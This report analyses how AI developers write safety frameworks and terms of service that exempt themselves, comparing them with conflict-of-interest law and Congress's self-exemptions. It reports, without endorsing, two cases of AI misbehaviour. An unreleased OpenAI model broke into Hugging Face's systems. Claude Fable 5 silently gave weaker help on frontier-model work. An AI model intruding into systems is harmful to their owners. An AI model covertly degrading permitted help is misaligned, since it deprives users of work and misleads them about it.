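# Self-exempting rules in AI developer commitments and what conflict-of-interest law suggests

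## When the author of a rule is also bound by it

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, write many of the rules meant to restrain them. They publish the most important of these rules as safety frameworks, which name the model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and state what it will do when a model has them. Because the developer writes the rule that binds it, it can sometimes escape that rule through an express exception, the definition of a term, or a failure to cover the developer's own conduct. A rule with such a gap is a self-exempting rule. The problem is much older than AI. Judges, company directors and stock exchanges have had to decide matters in which they had a stake, and lawmakers have developed various ways to handle these conflicts.

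In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied a safety rule from its Preparedness Framework to one of its own models and, within two weeks, announced that it would revise the framework. Under the framework, first published in December 2023, a model's cybersecurity capability counts as "Critical", the highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. It had placed earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model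 as an agent.

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the work being monitored. Astra was only part of the reason for these precautions. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also said in the statement that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The news outlet Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that the rewrite was already under way, now that models were nearing or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Most of the framework's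 text dates from 2023. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened.

Nothing in this sequence shows a breach. The framework allows the release of a dangerous model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI held back valuable work in the meantime. But OpenAI had defined Critical, run the evaluations, chosen the outside organisations that would help with testing, and decided that the safeguards were good enough, and it would also write the framework's next version.

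### Conflict of interest

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to others to decide on certain grounds and also stand to gain or lose from the outcome in a way that could bias the decision. The conflict comes from the decision-maker's position, so an observer can identify it before any decision is made and without knowing anyone's motives, and it remains a conflict even if the decision turns out to be right. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict even if she would have ruled against the company. Courts therefore require her to recuse herself without proof of bias, following the old maxim that no one may judge their own cause. A developer that has promised to judge a model by its dangers, and that earns money by releasing it, is in a similar position however sincere its staff are.

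Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies this idea when it chooses outside reviewers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation may not have one either, and they may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. None of these criteria concerns honesty. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could not meet them, yet they "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". This is not a scandal, because someone inside the company has to decide, but it does mean that the two people who make the final decision have a conflict of interest.

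### The commitments and the frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable unless mitigated, and would assess whether its models had crossed them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

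The promise was voluntary, and its wording left the companies considerable discretion. Home governments were to have a say on thresholds "as appropriate". Companies were to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks, and they could change their approach if they published their reasons. The Seoul text is now mainly of historical interest, but later frameworks have kept its division of labour.

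By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three matter most here:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4 of July 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits it to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.
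- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, is the text behind the Astra decisions. An internal advisory group recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees them.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A newsletter reviewer, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

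The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, which gives the developer's promise legal force. But the developer still defines the thresholds it must respect, so if it finds a rule too burdensome, it has a new reason to rewrite the rule before it would have to break it.

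### Four powers

An author can escape their own rule, deliberately or without much meaning to, by deciding whom it covers, where the threshold lies, who does the measuring, or when to amend or waive it.

Coverage comes first because everything else depends on it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has released to the public and any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They cover other internal models only if Anthropic has determined that those models could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models in an earlier report. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also decided for itself what its monitoring covered. It concentrated on the internal deployments and training runs that it considered riskiest and, by its own account, did not monitor all the other runs in which models used tools.

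A rule that covers the right models may still set its threshold where it suits the developer, or set one so hard to pin down that nobody can show when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if the company determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. By setting the threshold and deciding when a model has crossed it, Anthropic therefore also decides when outsiders must be let in. It has since given up a little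 of this control by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors, to ask for an outside review.

Someone must then measure the model, and who does it matters more when the measurement relies more on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) added that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength. That was a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, but Anthropic both judged the model and decided how to respond.

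Finally, the author may amend the rule, which changes it for every later case, whereas a waiver allows a departure in one case and leaves the rule in place. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The section on Risk Reports contains something close to a standing waiver, since Anthropic commits there either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), likewise called its framework a living document.

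The developers have a legitimate case for keeping this last power. They wrote their first frameworks before the dangerous capabilities existed, and some of the rules turned out badly. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that hurrying made the testing worse. That may well be true. But outsiders have trouble telling a wise amendment from a convenient one, because both tend to come when a model gets close to the threshold and the rule's defects and burdens become visible.

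Not all developers defend the arrangement as ideal. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide who must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Until such bodies exist, the alternative to a rule written by the developer is often no rule.

### When a rule constrains

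A simple test helps to tell a rule that restrains its author from one that merely describes what the author was going to do anyway. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance that someone the developer does not control detects the breach and acts on it, and L the loss the developer then suffers, including damage to its reputation. The rule constrains when

p × L > G.

The phrase "does not control" matters because a compliance officer whom the chief executive can overrule adds little to p. An employee who can speak in public adds more. Anthropic's undertakings to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns, therefore have some value even though it employs the staff.

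The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company's framework forbids any use of a dangerous model, internal or external, until certain safeguards are ready. The company would gain $100 million by skipping the wait. The chance that an outsider detects the breach and acts is 0.4, and the resulting fines, lost customers and bad press would cost $400 million. The expected loss is $160 million, which is more than the gain, so the company follows the rule. The table shows what happens to the rule when the company uses each power in turn.

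| Power used | G ($ million) | p | L ($ million) | p × L ($ million) | Does the rule constrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | Yes |
| Leave internal use out of the rule | 70 | 0.02 | 400 | 8 | No |
| Word the threshold vaguely | 100 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | No |
| Keep all measurement in-house | 100 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | No |
| Amend the rule before release | 100 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | No |

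In the second row, the company gains $70 million of the $100 million by using the model internally. Hardly anyone outside can see this, and anyone who did could not point to a breach. The row also shows how the test can mislead. Under the surviving ban on public release, the remaining gain is only $30 million against an expected loss of $160 million, so the rule looks stronger than before, but only because it no longer prevents most of what the company wanted to do. The test therefore has to be applied to the conduct that made people want a rule, even if the text no longer covers it.

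A vague threshold and in-house measurement both lower p. If the threshold is vague, outsiders may see the test results and still be unable to prove that the model exceeds it, so fewer of them act. If the company does the measuring in-house, they never see the results. Amending the rule raises p, because the company publishes the change and nearly everyone notices. But it lowers L, since critics can complain of a retreat but no customer, court or regulator can point to a broken promise. A duty to publish amendments therefore does less than it seems to, unless the people who read them can penalize the company for a bad one.

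G can also change for reasons outside the developer's control. If rivals press ahead, a developer loses more by keeping a rule. Anthropic cites this to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what others do: a careful developer that pauses while others continue may lose its influence and leave the least careful to set the pace. It now commits to delaying its most capable models, where necessary, if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. The argument from competition may be right, but those are mostly the situations in which a developer loses least by delaying, so the promise binds most firmly when G is low.

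L includes only the developer's losses. If a model helped to cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. A rule can therefore fail the test even where breaking it would do the world far more harm than good.

The test does not account for people keeping rules because they believe in them. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it had reached that view only the night before, largely from internal results that few outsiders could have known. So p was probably low, yet the company still disclosed the finding and paused work. Conviction is one explanation. Another is that the Hugging Face break-in had already brought scrutiny, which raised both p and L for anything OpenAI might later seem to have hidden. A third is that the precautions protected OpenAI's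 own systems, which would make G smaller than it looks. The public record does not show which of these mattered most. The test can still be used to judge how strongly a rule would bind a company if conviction weakened, as it might under a new chief executive or with a rival a month ahead.

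## Restrictions that leave out the developer and its affiliates

A developer can escape its own restriction through an express exception, a definition or silence. Express exceptions are the rarest, perhaps because any reader can spot them. The current terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no sentence that exempts the developer's affiliates (its parent, its subsidiaries and any sister companies under the same parent). The developers hardly need one, because a contract restrains the party it names, which in these restrictions is the customer.

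### Contracts that forbid competing models

Companies that sell access to AI models usually forbid customers from using them to build rival models. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users of ChatGPT may not use "Output", meaning whatever the service generates, "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid businesses from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid software makers who build on its models from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

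All three companies develop such models themselves without breaking their own terms, because the terms only restrict models that "compete" with them. OpenAI, for example, cannot compete with itself, so only others can breach its restriction.

Google's terms also come closest to an explicit exemption. Customers who use its APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls Google's services, must accept general terms acknowledging that Google "may develop products or services that may compete with the API Clients", meaning the customers' own products (Google, 2021). A Gemini customer agrees both to this and to the ban on competing models. In a summary of changes to the terms, Google described the sentence as a clarification, and that seems right, because Google would have been free to compete without it. The sentence names only Google LLC, but its affiliates are also free to compete because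 the terms don't restrict them.

OpenAI's agreement for businesses has a different kind of express exception to its competitor clause. Customers may use output to develop models that sort or classify data, as long as they do not distribute or sell those models. They may also use it to customise models that OpenAI provides through its paid services. The agreement defines "affiliate" for both parties, but it makes only the customer liable for "all acts and omissions of its Affiliates" that use the service. The competitor clause places no matching limit on OpenAI.

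The contracts do restrict the developers in other ways. OpenAI may not use a business customer's content to develop or improve its services without explicit consent, and Anthropic may not train models on its business customers' content. OpenAI gives individual users less protection, since it may use their content to improve its services unless they opt out. It also assigns them ownership of their output but limits what they may do with it.

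A customer with a lot of bargaining power can improve some of these terms. On April 30, 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved its own version of the OpenAI agreement. Unlike the online version of May 2025, it forbids OpenAI to use customer content "for commercial advantage" without consent, and it drops OpenAI's right to suspend the service merely because the customer has violated the agreement. The ban on competing models is word for word the same, and the contract doesn't show whether the agency asked for a change to it.

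The scope of the bans is often unclear. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited the use of its services to develop "machine learning models or related technology" of any kind, which on its face covered a spam filter. The Gemini terms now cover only competing models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid individual users from developing competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine learning model. A biologist who trains a small image classifier with Claude's help breaches the terms if "including" extends the ban to all models, but probably doesn't if the word only introduces examples of competing products. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially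 in strictness and specificity, with particular complications for researchers in security, psychology and computational social science.

A vague ban does little harm to the developer that wrote it, because the developer chooses whom to pursue. Anthropic may suspend a business customer that it "reasonably believes" is breaking the competitor clause. OpenAI's business agreement excludes claims for lost profits in most disputes, but not when the customer has broken the restrictions. A cap of one year's fees still limits what OpenAI can recover, unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

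### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Its licence prohibited people from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model (excluding Llama 2 or derivative works thereof)". The April 2024 licence for Llama 3 kept the rule but named Llama 3 in the exception. Because the exception covered the product, outsiders could use Llama's output to improve Llama but not a rival model. Meta owned the model and needed no licence, so the restriction did not bind it.

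The same licence counted other companies' affiliates towards its user limit. A company needed separate permission from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out, so a large rival could not avoid the limit by taking the licence through a small subsidiary.

Meta dropped its ban on training other models on Llama's output with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but developers who distributed such a model had to give it a name beginning with "Llama". The largest Llama 3.1 model was far more capable than any Llama 2 model, so if the ban was meant to contain danger, Meta should have tightened it. Dropping it suggests that the ban had protected Meta's market position and that Meta had come to value wide adoption more.

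### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its competitor clause through the model. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted a passage from the card the same day. The passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems or AI chip design. Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests, and the user would not see the change. Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and retraining a small number of parameters. The safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, however, were visible to the user.

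Ready, who runs a small travel site, had trained his own models to sort its search results. He objected that ordinary software companies now do much of what only AI laboratories once did, and that a customer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had restricted it. According to Ready, Anthropic said that 0.03% of developers were affected. That figure may have been accurate, but customers could not check it or find out whether they were affected.

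The system card justified the limits partly by pointing out that using Claude to develop competing models "already violates our Terms of Service". That was true. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts, dates the business terms in force in May 2026 to June 17, 2025, and an earlier version archived by Anthropic has almost the same clause. But the clause and the hidden limits did not cover the same conduct. A university group that builds a pretraining pipeline to study how models learn may have no competing product, so the limits could affect it even if it complied with the terms. A start-up that uses Claude to build a rival chatbot on top of someone else's model breaches the terms but might never have been affected by the limits.

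The terms do not single out open-weight research either, and the competitor clause does not mention open weights. Using Claude to train an open-weight model breaks the clause if that model competes with Anthropic's products, even if the model is free, because a free product can take customers from a paid one. Using Claude to study an existing open-weight model without building a rival does not break it. The larger dispute over open weights, in July, was about public policy and did not change the contract. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models.

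By June 11, Anthropic had told *Wired* that it was walking the policy back, according to *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026). It kept the restrictions, which it had built to keep Chinese laboratories out, and changed only how it enforced them, according to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The loudest complaints had come from Western researchers.

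The speed of the reversal shows that publicity can change a developer's behavior when the people harmed are its own customers and can identify the harm. They could identify it only because Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its system card. The reversal gave them notice, but neither the old terms nor the new ones limit Anthropic's own use of Claude to build its next model, which is the work the safeguards were meant to slow down elsewhere.

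### Rules that begin at public release

A rule can also leave out the developer that made it by applying only when a product is released. The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is an early example. Companies promised to develop a programme of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, "for all major public releases of new models within scope", and to report on capabilities and limitations for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Neither promise covered models that a company used only internally. The main commitment that did cover unreleased models was to protect their weights from theft.

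The words "within scope" narrowed the promises further. Promises about particular models covered only those stronger overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" that made the promise. Suppose a company's best model scores 80 on an overall measure of ability. A new model that scores 81 is in scope, but the existing model is not, nor is a new one that scores 79, even if that new model is cheaper, behaves worse and reaches a hundred times as many people.

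The order of events can also matter, because the comparison is with the best model the company has *produced*, not the best it has released. If the company builds a model that scores 90, keeps it for internal use and then releases a weakened version that scores 85, a literal reader could conclude that neither model triggers the public testing and reporting promises, because the company never released the stronger one and the weaker one does not beat it. There is no sign that any signatory relied on this reading, but companies now release models in this order. Constantin reported in June that Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public since April 2026 because it was so good at exploiting security flaws, and that Fable 5 was a tamed version of it.

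Anthropic had signed an earlier text in July 2023, along with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of its promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, which it illustrated with models already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. This avoided the problem of the stronger model kept in-house but created another, because a company behind the frontier could release a much better model than its last one without those promises applying.

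Drafters have practical reasons to start a rule at release. A release has a date, is visible to outsiders, and exposes many people to the model at once. A single training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, most of which nobody will use, and a full safety report on each would waste effort. The European Union's AI Act (2024) likewise attaches its duties for general-purpose models mainly to placing them on the market. Its recitals suggest excluding a developer's purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

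A model can do harm before it is released. A thief can copy it, staff can misuse it, and it can act in ways its developer did not intend while it writes code or runs experiments. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a duty to test before release or report at release would have come too late. Some rules have closed part of this gap. The Seoul commitments of 2024 covered developing a model as well as deploying it, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use. The remaining gap depends on which internal models a developer must assess and when.

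### Texts that count affiliates in

Developers and legislators know how to write rules that cover a whole corporate group, and they do so when they expect someone to use an affiliate to evade a rule. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies controlled from regions where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Before that, a company based in one of those regions could have used Claude through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

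A restriction based on control can exclude companies that one based only on ownership percentages would not. Suppose a company in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The first company's indirect stake in the software firm is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which is less than half. Yet it can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the software firm, so it controls both. A rule that follows control therefore excludes the software firm, while a rule that only multiplied percentages would allow it.

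SB 53 counts affiliates for a different purpose, to measure a developer's revenue. Its heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation and that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich group from placing its AI work in a small subsidiary and claiming a small company's exemption. It does not extend a developer's duties to affiliates that are not developers themselves.

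The effect of a restriction depends heavily on its wording. In a hypothetical example, a parent company, Halden Group, owns Halden Labs, which trains models, and Halden Cloud, which rents out computers. Halden Labs takes in $150 million a year from outside customers, Halden Cloud takes in $700 million, and the parent has no revenue of its own. Halden Labs has a model that is dangerous without safeguards, and Halden Cloud would like to use it to run its data centres. Each row of the table gives a different wording of the restriction.

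| Wording | Halden Labs | Halden Cloud | Halden Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Customers may not use the model without safeguards" | Free | Free, unless it signs as a customer | Free, unless it signs as a customer |
| "Halden Labs will not release the model to the public without safeguards" | Bound at release only | Free | Free |
| "Halden Labs will not use or release the model without safeguards" | Bound | Free, if it obtains a copy | Free |
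| "Halden Labs and the companies it controls will not use or release the model without safeguards" | Bound | Free, because the parent controls it | Free |
| "Halden Labs and its affiliates will not use or release the model without safeguards", signed by all three | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| A law for developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million | Bound | Counted but not bound | Counted but not bound |

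In the last row, the laboratory's $150 million alone is well below the limit, but the group's $850 million exceeds it. In the fifth row, who signs matters as much as the word "affiliates", because a subsidiary cannot bind its parent or sister company by promising on their behalf. If only Halden Labs signed, it might be in breach when Halden Cloud misused the model, but nobody could enforce the promise against Halden Cloud.

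A test based on control also leaves out much of the AI industry. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% in the company, and it was also a major supplier of computing power and a seller of OpenAI's models. The stake alone would not normally make Microsoft an affiliate under a control test, so a rule written for "the developer and its affiliates" would probably not cover a partner like this. Accounting rules on related parties are broader because they cover significant influence as well as control.

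### Whether the exemption follows the risk

Developers have three main reasons for treating themselves differently from their customers. The commercial reason is to protect their investment. A company can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation, and acquire some of its ability for much less than the original cost. A Hacker News commenter quoted what appears to be Anthropic's help page, where the company objects to customers "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". Other software companies write similar clauses. Such a clause may be too broad or bad for competition, but it need not be hypocritical, because a developer doesn't need to protect its investment from itself.

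The other two reasons for exempting the developer concern safety. The security argument is that staff have to work with models that lack safeguards to learn what the models can do, and they can do this on secure machines under observation, whereas customers include people whom the developer cannot identify and who may be trying to deceive it. The accountability argument is that a developer has a name, assets and a regulator, so people harmed by its model know whom to sue, while an anonymous account holder can disappear.

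One way to test these arguments is to imagine an outsider with the same security, staff monitoring and exposure to lawsuits as the developer. If the rule would let that outsider do what the developer does, the exemption is based on a difference in risk; otherwise, it is based on who wrote the rule.

Restricting access to models without safeguards can be justified. Developers sometimes give access to outside testers they trust, so the restriction separates people who can handle the model safely from people who may not be able to. Anthropic's ownership rule is harder to justify because it excludes companies with a barred owner, however careful they are. But a foreign government could force even a careful company to cooperate, whatever its staff wanted, so ownership is at least evidence of risk. The rule also costs Anthropic sales, which makes a self-serving motive less likely, although it denies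 Claude to some potential rivals as well.

The competitor clauses fail the test if a developer defends them as safety measures. Anthropic's terms bar rivals from training a competing model with Claude, whether their security is better than Anthropic's or nonexistent. Anthropic's system card argued that hidden enforcement would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", but willingness to break a commercial contract is a poor measure of willingness to build something dangerous. Anthropic could reply that it cannot inspect every rival and that a ban on all of them is the only rule it can enforce. That is a fair argument for a default ban, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic decide the exceptions, as the clause does, since Anthropic loses money when it approves a competitor.

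The internal-use gap is the hardest to justify. A hospital and a developer might each run the same model on its own closed network, with the same precautions. A rule that applies only when a model is supplied to others can cover the hospital's copy but not the developer's. Yet the developer's use may well be riskier, because its staff can switch off safeguards and may give the model access to the code that trains its successors. Accountability does not justify the exemption, because even a developer that is easy to sue has broken no promise if it promised nothing about internal use. The accountability argument is even weaker for affiliates, because a sister company like Halden Cloud may have neither the laboratory's safety staff nor any public commitment of its own.

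The developer and outside parties need not follow the same procedures. For example, a developer might reasonably keep the details of an internal test secret even if it would have to publish those of a released product. Different treatment is easier to justify when it changes how someone checks compliance than when it removes the duty altogether.

### Legislators under their own laws

Political writers have long demanded that people who make rules live under them. In *Federalist* 57 (1788), one of the essays written to win support for the US Constitution, James Madison asked what would stop members of the House of Representatives from favouring themselves and a particular class of society. Part of his answer was that they could make no law "which will not have its full operation on themselves and their friends". Including friends matters because a legislator who can exempt his associates from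 a law keeps much of the benefit of exempting himself. Madison thought that sharing the burden would give rulers and people common interests. He relied above all on the spirit of the people to enforce this rule, because he believed they would not tolerate a law that did not bind the legislature.

Congress exempted itself from several employment laws through their definitions of "employer", without having to state the exemption explicitly. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave private employees the right to organise, and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage and overtime pay. Both excluded the United States, and therefore Congress, from the definition. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did the same in its ban on discrimination at work, as did the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Congress later extended some of these protections to many federal employees, but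 it left out most of its own staff or let its own chambers handle their complaints.

Congress had a serious argument for exempting itself from labour law. If an agency under the president could inspect a senator's office or prosecute its managers, a president could use labour law against political opponents. Like the developers' argument from security, this was based on a real danger in letting outsiders in. But it was an objection to having the executive branch enforce the law, and it did not justify denying congressional aides overtime pay.

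The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 separated the two questions. It applied eleven workplace laws to the legislative branch, including those on pay, discrimination, family leave and safety, and set up an Office of Compliance within that branch to administer them. The office was not fully independent, because congressional leaders appointed its board. But staff could take many kinds of claims to federal court, where members of Congress had no say in the outcome.

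The repeal was partial. The Freedom of Information Act still does not apply to Congress, and staff in members' offices had no right to form unions until their chamber approved regulations, which the House did only in 2022. Under the 1995 act, employees had to go through counselling, then mediation, then a waiting period before suing. The Treasury paid the settlements, so for more than twenty years members personally paid almost nothing for breaking the law. In 2018, after a series of sexual harassment scandals, Congress removed the compulsory counselling and mediation and required members to repay the Treasury for settlements and awards over harassment they had personally committed.

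## Danger thresholds that developers set and revise

Even when a rule covers a model, the developer must decide whether the model is dangerous enough for the rule to require anything. Safety frameworks set this point with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The developer makes several choices in linking the harm it fears to the safeguard it must adopt, and it can revisit any of them when a model nears the threshold.

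### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts setting a danger threshold with a threat scenario, an account of how someone could use a model to cause great harm. In a typical biological scenario, a person with a science degree but little laboratory experience wants to make a known pathogen, and a chatbot helps with the steps that textbooks leave out. The developer chooses the scenarios, so a danger it overlooks or sets aside never gets a threshold.

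It then defines a capability level, which describes how capable a model must be for the scenario to become realistic. The description usually depends on an adjective such as "meaningful" or "significant", which the developer must later interpret.

Developers cannot responsibly test the threshold description directly, because that would mean letting volunteers make a pathogen. They use indicators instead, which range from sets of questions to trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a trial in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps towards a biological weapon, with and without a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

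Someone still has to judge whether the result is "meaningful", because the word doesn't specify how large or how statistically certain the effect must be. Suppose that 40 novices work with the model and 40 without it, and that 12 of the first group and 6 of the second succeed. The success rate is twice as high with the model (30% versus 15%), but in so small a trial the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points. One manager could truthfully report that the success rate doubled, and another that the trial found no statistically significant effect.

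Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its trial, people with the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold, but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies used their discretion to be careful, but they could have concluded from the same evidence that their models were below the threshold without contradicting their frameworks.

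The developer also decides which safeguards the threshold requires and whether they are good enough. A strict framework would set one number for the threshold and another for the safeguards in advance. For example, if novices using the model succeed more than 20% of the time, the filters must stop 99% of a team of expert testers' attempts to get around them. Most frameworks instead name a goal, such as reducing the risk sufficiently, and let the developer decide when it has met that goal.

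### The biological threshold in three texts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons, based on the same concern. Their wording differs enough that the same model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

| Text and level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats, with "meaningful" help from the model |
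| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new one |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | For example, expert teams with moderate resources | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
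| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

A model that is useless to novices but helps a trained team produce a known pathogen faster would cross neither of OpenAI's levels as written, because the lower one is about novices and the upper one is about new threats or full automation. It probably wouldn't cross Anthropic's levels either, unless the pathogen could do more damage than COVID-19. It might cross Google DeepMind's if the team had no more than medium resources and the expected harm were severe. Such a model may be unlikely, since whatever helps experts tends to help beginners too. But the example shows that whether a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on which scenario the developer chose when setting it.

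OpenAI measures the help its model gives against a fixed baseline, the tools that existed in 2021. If a developer instead compared its model with whatever was on the market, each new release by a rival would make its own model look less dangerous, even though would-be attackers were better equipped than before.

The cyber thresholds differ more. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the texts and found that Anthropic had no cyber threshold at all. An earlier version of its policy named the danger but put off defining the level, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without resolving the question, although Anthropic continued to test for it. Google DeepMind's single level and OpenAI's High describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical has no equivalent elsewhere, so if Anthropic had trained a model like Astra, no cyber threshold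 in that version of its policy would have applied. Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, which shows that a company can be cautious without a threshold, but at the time it had made no commitment to do so.

Two companies may measure different things even when they are concerned about the same harm. OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by how much additional harm would result. A model locked in a secure building could therefore meet OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's.

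### Grading and translating the thresholds

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each company on each criterion, 780 pairs in all, the graders gave a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

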